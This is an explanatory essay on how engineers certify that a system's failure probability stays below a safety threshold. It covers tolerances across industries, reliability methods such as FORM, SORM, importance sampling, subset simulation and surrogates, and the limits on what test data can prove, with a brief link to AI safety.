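# Certifying that a system's response stays below a safety threshold: probability bounds in engineering and their use for AI

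## What does it mean to certify that a response stays below a safety threshold?

Engineers usually judge the safety of a structure or machine by comparing one number, its response, with a limit. The stress in a bridge girder has to stay below what the steel can bear, and the temperature of a reactor core has to stay below the point at which the fuel melts. For a long time, structural designers made that comparison using a specified minimum strength, a specified load and a safety factor between the two. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, partly blames this habit for the fact that some engineers still believe a structure can be absolutely safe. Absolute safety would take infinite resources, so designers can only make the probability of failure acceptably small. Camilleri (2002) complained that the safety factors in the design codes of the time gave no indication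 of how safe the finished structure was.

Certification makes the probability explicit. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as the problem of showing that

P[G(X) ≥ a] ≤ ε.

Aviation, nuclear power and structural engineering all have targets of roughly this form. In 2022, Harald Rueß and Simon Burton proposed methods of this kind as a foundation for safe AI.

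A steel beam under a floor illustrates the symbols. The random input X is the heaviest load that the floor puts on the beam in a year, in kilonewtons per metre of beam. The response function G converts this load into the largest bending stress in the steel. For a beam that rests freely on two supports, G(X) = XL²/8Z, where L is the span and Z, the section modulus, measures how well the cross-section resists bending. With a span of 6 metres and a section modulus of 500 cubic centimetres, a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre produces a stress of 180 megapascals. The threshold a is the stress at which the steel begins to deform permanently, about 250 megapascals for an ordinary structural steel. The beam reaches it at a load of 27.8 kilonewtons per metre, so the failure probability P[G(X) ≥ a] is the probability that the year's heaviest load is at least that large. The tolerance ε is the largest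 failure probability that the owner or the design code accepts. Camilleri gives 1 in 10,000 a year for normal cases.

Real beams also vary in strength and dimensions, so for them X is a list of random inputs. If the strength varies, the designer can use the stress divided by the strength as the response and set the threshold at 1. Thoft-Christensen explains that a failure probability has no clear meaning without a reference period (here, a year), because loads change over time and the probability of meeting a given load depends on how long the structure is exposed to it.

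Some systems fail when the response is too low. Owhadi and colleagues use the example of a steel ball fired at a steel plate. They define failure from the gunner's point of view, so the shot fails if the hole has zero area. Changing the sign of both the response and the threshold turns this case into the standard one.

A designer could in principle insist on ε = 0, and Owhadi and colleagues report that value for the earthquake design of nuclear plants. The design must then withstand the worst value of every input at once. Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a column that supports six floors. Suppose each floor carries its maximum load 1 percent of the time, and the loads change every hour, independently of each other. The probability that all six maxima coincide at any time in 50 years is then about one in a million. Designing the column for that case would waste material if the loads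 really are independent, but a single event that filled every floor at once would invalidate the calculation.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

The designer cannot know next year's heaviest load, even with more study. This kind of variation is *aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), and the probability distribution P describes it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, in this case not knowing P or G exactly. More data or better physics can reduce it.

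Structural engineers use an older division of uncertainty into three kinds, which matches this one fairly well. Physical uncertainty, in Thoft-Christensen's terms, is the scatter in loads, materials and dimensions, and it is aleatoric. Statistical uncertainty is imperfect knowledge of P, which arises because engineers must infer the distribution from a limited sample. Model uncertainty concerns G. Formulas for the response simplify the physics and leave out variables, and even with exact inputs they rarely predict the response of a civil engineering structure with high accuracy. Engineers usually correct for this by multiplying the prediction by another random variable, the ratio of actual to predicted response, but they then need to know the distribution of that ratio.

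If the designer knew both G and P, they could compute the failure probability, though the computation might be heavy. Determining G and P is harder, because the evidence usually fits many response functions and many distributions, which give different probabilities for rare events. Suppose that the yearly maximum load on the beam averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2. If the maxima follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the load reaches 27.8 about once in 20,000 years. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that engineers often fit to yearly maxima, the load reaches 27.8 about once in 260 years, even with the same average and standard deviation. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the beam passes under the normal distribution but fails under the Gumbel. A few decades of records will seldom include a load near 27.8, so the choice between the curves depends largely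 on how well they fit ordinary years.

### Failure probability and confidence

Because samples can mislead, engineers who learn about P from them state both a bound and a confidence level, as in "we are 95 percent confident that failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000". The 1 in 1,000 is a limit on how often the system fails over a long run of uses. The 95 percent describes the procedure that produced this limit. If the engineers repeated the test campaign many times with fresh samples, at least 95 percent of the resulting bounds would be true. The bound from the campaign they ran is either true or false. The remaining 5 percent is not a probability that the system fails, so adding it to the 1 in 1,000 would be a mistake.

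US law on aircraft structures has this two-level form. *Material strength properties and material design values*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), governs the strength that a manufacturer may assume for a material. If the failure of a single member would make a component lose its structural integrity, the material must have at least the assumed strength with 99 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence. If other members would safely take over the load, the required probability drops to 90 percent, still at 95 percent confidence.

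Testing more specimens usually lets the manufacturer assume a higher strength at the same confidence, because the allowance for an unlucky sample shrinks, even though the metal itself is no stronger. The same data can also support a modest bound at high confidence or a stricter bound at lower confidence, so a bound based on sample data is incomplete without its confidence level. A bound that follows from assumptions alone, such as a physical limit on the load, has no confidence level, and anyone who doubts it has to challenge the assumptions.

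### Tolerances in use

Tolerances differ widely between industries. Owhadi and colleagues cite 0.05 for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mines and 10⁻⁹ for aviation. These figures come from a mix of accident statistics, convention and judgment about what the public will accept.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance for airliner systems, limits each "catastrophic failure condition" to an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Such a condition would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together. Checking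 that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed, as a rough guess, that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or 10⁻⁹.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, so a hundred conditions at the limit would add up to 10⁻⁷. It is often misread as the maximum probability of a catastrophic event per flight hour, which is how Owhadi and colleagues quote it. The FAA can count a calculated value up to three times higher as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and as a rule no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The agency has kept the values because it considers the safety aircraft have achieved in service acceptable.

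In structural engineering Owhadi and colleagues cite a formula for the maximum failure probability from any cause:

ε = 10⁻⁴ K n_d / n_r

Here n_d is the number of years the structure is meant to last, and n_r is the number of people its failure would endanger. *Risk analysis and the acceptable probability of failure* (Duckett, 2005), a two-page article on published recommendations for failure and load criteria, gives the values of the social factor K. Expressed per year, K is 0.005 for dams and other places of public safety, 0.05 for homes, offices and industrial buildings, 0.5 for bridges, and 5 for towers, masts and offshore structures. For an office building with a life of 50 years and 100 people at risk, the tolerated probability of failure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ over its whole life. Multiplying both sides of the formula by n_r shows that, if a failure kills everyone at risk, the expected number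 of deaths may not exceed 10⁻⁴ K for each year of the structure's life. This limit is a thousand times higher for an offshore platform than for a dam.

Design codes mostly set their targets by the type of building and the type of failure. The Nordic guidelines of 1978, which Camilleri reproduces, set yearly failure probabilities from 10⁻³, for a structure of minor importance that bends and still has strength in reserve, to 10⁻⁷, for an important one that breaks without warning. The Eurocode's usual target is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ over 50 years, nearly thirty times the formula's result for the office building. Camilleri justifies such levels by what society seems to accept. People tolerate more risk from activities they choose and profit from than from a nearby industrial plant.

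The one-in-a-million cancer risk has the weakest justification of these thresholds. Owhadi and colleagues report that US environmental legislation accepts at most a 10⁻⁶ increase in the lifetime chance of cancer from lifelong exposure to a substance. They also cite a 1993 conference paper by K. E. Kelly, who found no sound scientific, social or economic basis for the figure as a cleanup goal at hazardous waste sites. Other rules set different limits for cancer risk, which lends Kelly some support. Zamalloa-Chion's (2025) compilation of safety thresholds, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, lists 10⁻⁵ in the international guideline on impurities in medicines. For air pollutants, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figures are 10⁻⁶ for the general public but 10⁻⁴ for people who live near the plant that emits them.

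The same compilation covers nuclear power, recent building codes and *functional safety*, which concerns control and protection equipment that has to work when a hazard arises. The table gives its entries as probabilities or rates, converted from logarithms.

| Event | Highest accepted value | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage: United States, Japan | 10⁻⁴ | year |
| Reactor core damage: Canada, Finland, France, Russia | 10⁻⁵ | year |
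| Large radioactive release: United States, Japan | 10⁻⁵ | year |
| Large radioactive release: Canada | 10⁻⁶ | year |
| Large radioactive release: Finland | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | year |
| Large radioactive release: France, Russia | 10⁻⁷ | year |
| Dangerous failure of a safety function in continuous use (IEC 61508, lowest to highest level) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ | hour |
| Failure of a rarely used safety function when a hazard calls for it (IEC 61508, lowest to highest level) | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ | demand |
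| Random hardware failure affecting the brakes on all wheels of a car (ISO 26262) | 10⁻⁸ | hour |
| Failure of an ordinary building, neither sudden nor widespread (US code ASCE 7-22) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | year |
| Sudden and widespread failure of a hospital (ASCE 7-22) | 10⁻⁷ | year |

These numbers are easy to misread because their units differ. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁸ per hour, the strictest level for equipment in continuous use, is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year. That is close to the American figure for core damage, which looks ten thousand times looser because it is stated per year. The car figure covers random hardware faults but not mistakes in the software or the specification. Zamalloa-Chion traces the American nuclear figures to a policy that a plant should add less than 0.1 percent to the background risks of early death and cancer. Analysts used American data from the 1980s to turn that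 policy into absolute numbers, which are still used without an update.

### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

A tolerance is useful only if there is a way to show that the system meets it, and an estimate of the failure probability does not show this. Suppose an engineer simulates the beam 1,000 times with random loads and counts the failures. The share of failures is an unbiased estimate, which means that its average over many such sets of simulations would equal the true probability. But the estimate from a single set can easily be too low. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 simulations produce no failures about 37 percent of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

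An upper bound is a number U that the failure probability cannot exceed in any case the assumptions allow. If the bound relies on sample data, it holds at a stated confidence level. The certification inequality follows if U is at most ε, but it does not follow from an estimate below ε. In the beam example, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 260 are both estimates, and each is correct if the curve behind it is correct. A designer who cannot rule out either curve has to work with 1 in 260, and must also consider any other distribution that fits the records and puts more weight on heavy loads. Owhadi and colleagues generalise this idea by searching all the pairs of response function and distribution that the available information allows.

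Aviation practice lies somewhere between the two. The FAA concedes that data on component failures are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. It tells applicants to allow for this uncertainty conservatively, and to build extra conservatism into the analysis or the design where they cannot validate a critical assumption. These allowances raise the estimate, but without an explicit statement of which cases they cover, nobody can tell whether it is high enough to be a bound.

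An upper bound can be valid but too loose to be useful. The number 1 is an upper bound on any probability but certifies nothing, and a safe beam can be refused a certificate because the bound is loose. A value of U above ε therefore doesn't prove the beam unsafe. That would take a lower bound above ε, and without one there isn't enough information to decide. An engineer may then be tempted to add an assumption, such as a convenient bell curve, until U drops below ε. Owhadi and colleagues remark that such distortions may do limited harm for common events but are critical for rare ones. This matters here because a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ concerns very rare events.

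## How is a small failure probability computed when the model and the input distribution are known?

If the designer knows both the response function G and the distribution of the inputs X, the only remaining task is to compute the failure probability. This can still be difficult, because each evaluation of G may require a long simulation and perhaps only one input in a million causes failure. Many of the methods come from structural engineering, where they now provide the basis for the older safety factors.

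A safety factor is the strength of a part divided by the stress it has to carry. Suppose the steel of the floor beam has an average strength of 270 megapascals, and the heaviest load of the year causes an average stress of 180 megapascals. The safety factor on the averages is then 1.5, however much the strength and the load vary around them. Newer design codes split this number into partial factors, so the designer multiplies the load by one and divides the strength by another. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how such factors relate to a full probability calculation.

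### The reliability index

Let R be the strength (the resistance) and S the stress that the load causes. The beam fails when the reserve M = R − S is zero or less. If R and S are independent and normally distributed, M is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Subtracting the mean of M and dividing by its standard deviation turns M into a standard normal variable, so that

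P[M ≤ 0] = Φ(−β), with β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

Here μ and σ are means and standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The *reliability index* β is the margin between the mean response and the threshold, in standard deviations.

The yearly maximum load on the beam has a standard deviation of 2 kilonewtons per metre, which gives the stress a standard deviation of 18 megapascals. If the strength has a standard deviation of 24 megapascals, the reserve has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of √(24² + 18²) = 30. Then β = 90/30 = 3, and the failure probability is about 1.35 × 10⁻³ a year. If tighter control of the steel and the loads halved both standard deviations, the safety factor would still be 1.5, but β would rise to 6 and the failure probability would fall to about 10⁻⁹ a year.

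The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a model code for probabilistic design, uses β as a scale for failure probabilities, whatever the underlying distributions. A probability of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a β of 3.7, and 10⁻⁶ to about 4.75. Its *Target Reliability* sets yearly targets from 3.1 to 4.7, depending on the consequences of failure and the cost of preventing it, with 4.2 (about 10⁻⁵) for the most common case. The targets exclude failures from human error or ignorance, so a β of 4.2 doesn't predict how often real buildings collapse.

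The model code also limits the error of approximate methods, which, according to JCSS's *Reliability*, should not overestimate β by more than 5 percent of the target. At a target of 4.2, this allows the true failure probability to be about 2.5 times the computed one.

### The first-order reliability method

Most response functions are not simple differences of normal variables. Cornell published the first remedy in 1969, which was to replace the failure criterion with its linear approximation at the average inputs and divide its mean by its standard deviation as before. This amounts to fitting a flat surface around the mean values (*Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*, 2012). The result depends on how the engineer writes the criterion. For the beam, R − S ≤ 0 gives a β of 3, but the equivalent R/S − 1 ≤ 0 gives about 2.5.

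Hasofer and Lind removed this ambiguity in 1974 by measuring the distance to the boundary between safe and failing inputs. This distance is the same however the criterion is written. The *first-order reliability method* (FORM) uses it in three steps, which JCSS's *Annex C* describes in detail.

The first step is to transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables. For a single input x with cumulative distribution F, the new variable is u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), which maps the input's 99th percentile to the 99th percentile of the standard normal. Dependent inputs need a more elaborate transformation. In the new coordinates, the probability density is highest at the origin and falls with distance at the same rate in every direction.

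The engineer then looks for the failing point nearest to the origin, called the *design point*. Because the probability density falls with distance from the origin, this is the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure. The usual search replaces the boundary with its tangent at a trial point, moves to the point on that tangent nearest to the origin, and repeats this until the trial point barely changes.

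Finally, the method treats the boundary as a plane through the design point. The probability beyond a plane at distance β from the origin is exactly Φ(−β), in any number of dimensions.

In the beam example, the strength is 270 + 24u₁ and the stress is 180 + 18u₂, so the boundary is the line 90 + 24u₁ − 18u₂ = 0. The design point, the point on this line nearest the origin, is (−2.4, 1.8), at a distance β of 3. If the beam fails, the strength and stress are most likely to be near 212.4 megapascals each. Dividing the squared coordinates by β² shows that the strength contributes 64 percent of β² and the load 36 percent. The design point also yields partial factors for a design check, in which the designer divides the average strength by 1.27 and multiplies the average stress by 1.18. Both results are about 212.4 megapascals here, so a beam that just passes the check has a β of about 3.

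FORM takes very little computation when there are few inputs. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) reports a FORM program, written by ChatGPT, that computed a failure probability of 3.07 × 10⁻³ in six iterations. Ten million random simulations of the same problem gave 2.87 × 10⁻³.

### Curved boundaries and several design points

The plane is only an approximation if the boundary is curved. The transformation curves the beam's straight boundary if, for example, the yearly maximum load follows a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The design point then moves to a stress of about 235 megapascals, β drops to 2.71, and FORM gives a failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻³. Direct numerical integration gives 3.9 × 10⁻³. FORM therefore underestimates the failure probability, which is the unsafe direction, although its error in β is less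 than 2 percent.

The *second-order reliability method* (SORM) corrects for curvature. It fits a parabolic surface at the design point and multiplies the first-order result by a factor for each direction in which the boundary can bend:

P ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ (1 − βκ_j)^(−1/2).

The κ_j are the curvatures of the boundary, counted as positive where it bends around the origin. The formula becomes accurate as β grows. In the Gumbel case the single factor is about 1.13, which raises the estimate to 3.8 × 10⁻³ and removes most of the error.

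Both methods can fail when much of the failure probability lies away from the design point. Suppose a system with ten standard normal inputs fails whenever the inputs lie more than 3 units from the origin. FORM uses one point on the sphere of radius 3 and returns 1.35 × 10⁻³, but the true probability is 0.53. SORM returns infinity, because the curvature of the sphere is 1/β and every factor in its formula has a zero denominator. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) warns of such singularities in second-order formulas.

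A milder and more common case is a system with two or three design points. A search that finds only one misses the failure probability around the others. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) notes that design points can be hard to find when the response function is complicated. JCSS considers FORM and SORM adequate for a wide range of problems, but concedes that they provide no error estimates except in a few special cases. It recommends checking them with simulation, particularly when an engineer suspects several design points.

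### Plain Monte Carlo simulation

The most direct check is to count the failures in a set of random simulations, a method known as plain Monte Carlo simulation. If the true failure probability is p and the engineer makes N runs, the number of failures has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). The relative error of the estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is therefore

√((1 − p) / (Np)).

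Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 observed failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that means about 10⁸ runs, or 190 years of computing if each run takes a minute.

The great advantage of plain Monte Carlo is that the formula does not contain the number of inputs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015), an introduction to simulating rare failures, mentions that reliability problems with about a thousand inputs are not unusual. A grid with ten values for each of a thousand inputs would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ points. Zuev also calls plain Monte Carlo very robust, and engineers often use it to check other methods on problems where they can run enough simulations.

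### Importance sampling

Most of the 10⁸ runs are wasted on inputs that are obviously safe. In *importance sampling*, the engineer draws the inputs from a different density q, which produces failures more often. To correct for the change, each failing input x counts as f(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where f is the true density of the inputs. The average of these weights over all runs, with zero for the safe ones, is still an unbiased estimate of the failure probability.

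Suppose a system has one standard normal input and fails when that input exceeds 4.75, which happens with a probability of about 10⁻⁶. If the engineer moves the centre of the sampling distribution q to 4.75, about half the runs fail, each with a tiny weight. About 540 runs then give a 10 percent error, which would take 10⁸ runs with plain Monte Carlo. With more inputs, engineers often centre q on the design point from FORM.

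The best possible q is the true density restricted to the failing inputs and divided by the failure probability. Every run would then fail and carry the same weight, so the estimate would have no error. Gao and Karniadakis (2026) point out in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* that nobody can use this density directly, because it requires the failure probability and the exact set of failing inputs. Adaptive methods approach it through a series of sampling densities, each fitted to the most dangerous inputs found so far.

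A badly placed q can give a wrong estimate with a small apparent error. If the system above also failed below −4.75, samples centred on +4.75 would almost never reach the second region, so the 540 runs would give half the true probability, with an apparent error of 10 percent.

### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced a method that does not need to know in advance where the failures are, in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It reaches a rare failure through a series of lower thresholds. To exceed the actual threshold a, the response must first exceed each lower one, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each factor. With 1,000 samples per level, the procedure that Zuev describes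 runs as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from their true distribution, run the model on each and rank the responses.
2. Set the first intermediate threshold halfway between the 100th and the 101st largest response. By construction, the estimated probability of exceeding it is 0.1.
3. Use the 100 inputs above this threshold as the starting points of *Markov chains*, sequences in which a random change to each input produces the next. Each chain adds nine inputs that also exceed the threshold, which makes 1,000 again.
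4. Rank the responses of these 1,000 inputs and set the next threshold in the same way.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs exceed the actual threshold. Multiply the share that does so by 0.1 for every intermediate threshold.

The chains must sample sets of inputs from the true distribution, conditional on the response exceeding the current intermediate threshold. At each step, the algorithm proposes a random change to each standardised input separately. It accepts the change if the new value has a higher density than the old one, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. It then runs the model on the resulting set of inputs. If the response falls below the intermediate threshold, the algorithm rejects the whole set and counts the old one again. When the chain starts from the conditional distribution, moves between any two sets of inputs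 are equally frequent in both directions, so later samples follow the same distribution.

Au and Beck changed the inputs one at a time because the ordinary Metropolis algorithm, which accepts or rejects all the changes together, works badly with many inputs. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) explains that with many inputs, the ordinary algorithm's successive states are very highly correlated. Large steps are often rejected and small ones hardly change the state, so Zuev recommends a step size at which 30 to 50 percent of the complete candidates are accepted.

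For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo estimates the first of the six factors and Markov chains estimate the rest. This takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs instead of 10⁸, but the result is less precise. Even with independent samples, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5 percent, and their product about 23 percent. Correlation within the chains increases the error further.

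Zuev tested the method on a sum of 1,000 standard normal inputs, for which the exact failure probability is 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. A hundred repetitions, each with about 30,000 samples, gave an average estimate of 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰. The standard deviation of the estimates was 74 percent of their mean. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹⁰ samples to match the precision of one repetition. One repetition is enough to estimate the order of magnitude, but it is too imprecise to compare with a tolerance of similar size.

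Subset simulation can also miss failures altogether. At each level, it keeps only the 10% of inputs with the largest responses. If the response rises gradually towards a region where no failures occur but abruptly in a region where they do, the early levels can discard every sample near the failures. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS software library, acknowledges that such cases exist and advises analysts to use what they know about the system's physics.

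### Surrogate models

Even 5,500 runs are too many if each takes a day. Engineers therefore often use a few runs to train a *surrogate model*, a fast formula or simulation that approximates the full model, and then sample the surrogate. *A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases* (2025), a paper on reinforced concrete bridges, builds a surrogate for a problem with two inputs, starting from ten runs of the full model. An algorithm then selects further runs where the surrogate is least accurate.

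An error in the surrogate changes the estimate only if it puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold. For the beam with a fixed strength of 250 megapascals and normally distributed loads, the true failure probability is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A surrogate that predicts stresses 5 megapascals too low near the threshold, an error of 2 percent, gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The same error at stresses below 240 megapascals would not change the estimate. For this reason, *AL-SPCE* (2025) treats accuracy over the whole input range as unnecessary and adds training points where they most improve the failure estimate. Its method is for models whose response varies even when the inputs are the same.

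Gao and Karniadakis apply the same idea to a neural network. Their algorithm draws candidate inputs from the current importance sampling density. It gives priority to candidates whose predicted response is close to the threshold, but also spreads them out to avoid running the full model twice on nearly the same case. The new runs improve the network, which then guides the next sampling density. On test problems with up to 100 inputs, the method was about as accurate as adaptive importance sampling with the full model but needed far fewer full runs.

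A surrogate that fits the model well on average can still give an inaccurate failure probability. If the true response lies just below the threshold for a tenth of all inputs, an arbitrarily small error can shift the estimate by 0.1. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) cites a proof that sampling the surrogate alone can give wrong results however accurate the surrogate is. The hybrid method of Li and Xiu (2010) avoids this by using the surrogate only when its prediction is further than some distance η from the threshold, and running the full model otherwise. If η is at least as large as the surrogate's greatest error, every sample is correctly classified as safe or failed, and only the sampling error remains.

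The greatest error is hard to know, and a cautious η makes the buffer zone large, so the full model must be run on many samples. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later version that needs no η. This version runs the full model on the samples closest to the predicted boundary first and works outwards until the estimate settles. The paper's own method fits additional local surrogates inside the buffer zone, which saves more runs but again relies on approximations where errors matter most.

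Some recent applications have no such safeguard in the final count. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) estimates how often a power grid becomes unstable. It uses Kriging, a surrogate technique that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. But the final estimate treats each prediction as exact and is the share of a large sample, for example 100,000 inputs, for which the surrogate predicts instability.

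### The assumed tail

More runs and better surrogates reduce calculation error, but they cannot correct a wrong input distribution. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation. The t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. Each entry is the probability that the input exceeds its mean by more than the stated number of standard deviations.

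| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻² | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 56 |
| 4.75 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 820 |

In a hundred observations, an engineer would expect 2.3 values more than two standard deviations above the mean under a normal curve and 2.5 under a curve with a heavier tail, a difference too small to detect. If failure begins at 4.75 standard deviations, its probability is one in a million under the normal curve and one in 1,200 under the heavier-tailed one. An engineer who assumed the normal curve and ran 10⁸ simulations would report a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10 percent. That error accounts for the randomness of the simulation but not for the possibility that the assumed curve is wrong.

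When several distributions fit equally well, JCSS advises engineers to choose the one that gives the lowest reliability. The model code also allows engineers to average over uncertain assumptions, weighted by their probabilities. An engineer who gave the normal curve a weight of 90 percent and the t distribution 10 percent would get a failure probability of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than 80 times the result from the normal curve alone. Almost all of that probability comes from the t distribution, even though the engineer thought it unlikely. The result therefore changes almost in proportion to the t distribution's weight, which the data can hardly determine.

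## What can test data alone prove about rare failures?

An engineer who cannot justify a particular probability distribution for the inputs can instead test the real system under real conditions. The inputs then follow their true distribution P and the system itself produces the response, so the engineer doesn't need to know P or the response function G. However, the number of tests required becomes impractical as the acceptable probability of failure shrinks.

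### Tests without a failure

Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound at 95 percent confidence, the engineer looks for the value U at which n passes in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If the true failure probability is higher than U, a campaign without failures happens less than 5 percent of the time, so the engineer will rarely report a false bound. A thousand passes support a bound of 0.3 percent, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 passes. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

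Test data can still bound the failure probability when a few tests fail. The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure in n tests, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. The engineer has to fix the length of the campaign in advance and report the result whatever it is. A system whose failure probability is exactly U has a 5 percent chance of completing a given campaign without a failure, so someone who keeps repeating the campaign has a better than even chance of a failure-free one within 14 attempts. Repairing the fault after each failure is legitimate, but the repaired system is a new one and its test count restarts at zero.

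The same arithmetic makes it hard for even acceptable systems to pass. A system that only just meets the tolerance ε will almost always fail at least once in 3/ε tests. To have a 90 percent chance of passing them all, its failure probability must be about 28 times smaller than ε.

### Why another calculation gives 10¹⁸ tests

For aviation's failure limit of 10⁻⁹, the failure-free bound requires 3 billion tests. Owhadi and colleagues get about 10¹⁸ by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the observed share of failures. The inequality limits the probability that an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 strays far from its expected value. In n tests, the probability that the observed share falls below the true failure probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2). If the observed share is below ε/2, the engineer can conclude that the failure probability is below ε. At 95 percent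 confidence, this takes about 6/ε² tests, or about 6 million for a tolerance of 1 in 1,000.

The two counts differ mainly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which has a variance of 1/4. The result of a test that rarely fails has a variance of only about p, which is 250 times smaller when p is 1 in 1,000. Reducing the typical error of the observed share of failures to the order of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² tests if the variance is 1/4, but only about 1/ε if the variance is about ε. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5/ε² tests even if none of them fail.

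Owhadi and colleagues overstate the number of tests aviation would need when they put it at 10¹⁸. That many would be enough, but so would 3/ε, or three billion, if the system passes them all. This smaller count cannot be improved. A system with a failure probability slightly above ε passes n tests in a row with probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ, so any rule that required fewer than 3/ε passes would certify that system more than 5 percent of the time. Three billion tests are still far too many for most systems.

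### Setting a limit from ranked responses

Counting passes ignores how large the responses were. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to use their ranking. The chance that n independent responses all fall below the 95th percentile of their distribution is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 59. So with 95 percent confidence, the largest of 59 responses is at least as high as 95 percent of all the responses the system would give. This holds for any distribution and any number of input variables. Nuclear engineers apply the result to computer models by simulating a loss of coolant 59 times with random inputs and comparing the highest fuel-cladding temperature with the legal limit.

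A single freak response can make this limit very high. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, state the general version, which uses the r-th largest response instead of the largest. The engineer needs enough runs that, if each one exceeded the limit with probability ε, fewer than r of them would do so at most 5 percent of the time:

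Σ (from i = 0 to r − 1) C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. For ε = 0.05, using the second largest response as the limit requires 93 runs, and using the third largest requires 124. The extra runs give a limit that varies less from one campaign to the next.

For certification, Wilks's bound gives no more information than the count of passes. If the largest of 59 responses is below the threshold a, then all 59 tests have passed, and the failure-free bound gives the same 5 percent. The result is the same whether the largest response was just below the threshold or far below it.

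Wilks's bound applies to a finished design. In the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, the engineer uses the samples to choose the design. For the floor beam, the engineer draws a sample of yearly maximum loads and picks the smallest section modulus that keeps the stress below 250 megapascals under all of them. Only the heaviest load in the sample determines that choice, so 59 loads are again enough for a 5 percent bound.

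A frame with ten adjustable dimensions needs a larger sample because the engineer can adjust all ten to fit the particular loads sampled. If the problem is convex, which means among other things that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, at most ten of the sampled loads determine the best design. The formula above then applies with r = 10, and the engineer needs 311 samples to be 95 percent confident that a new load will make the chosen design fail with a probability of at most 5 percent. This guarantee depends on the number of adjustable dimensions but not on the number of random inputs.

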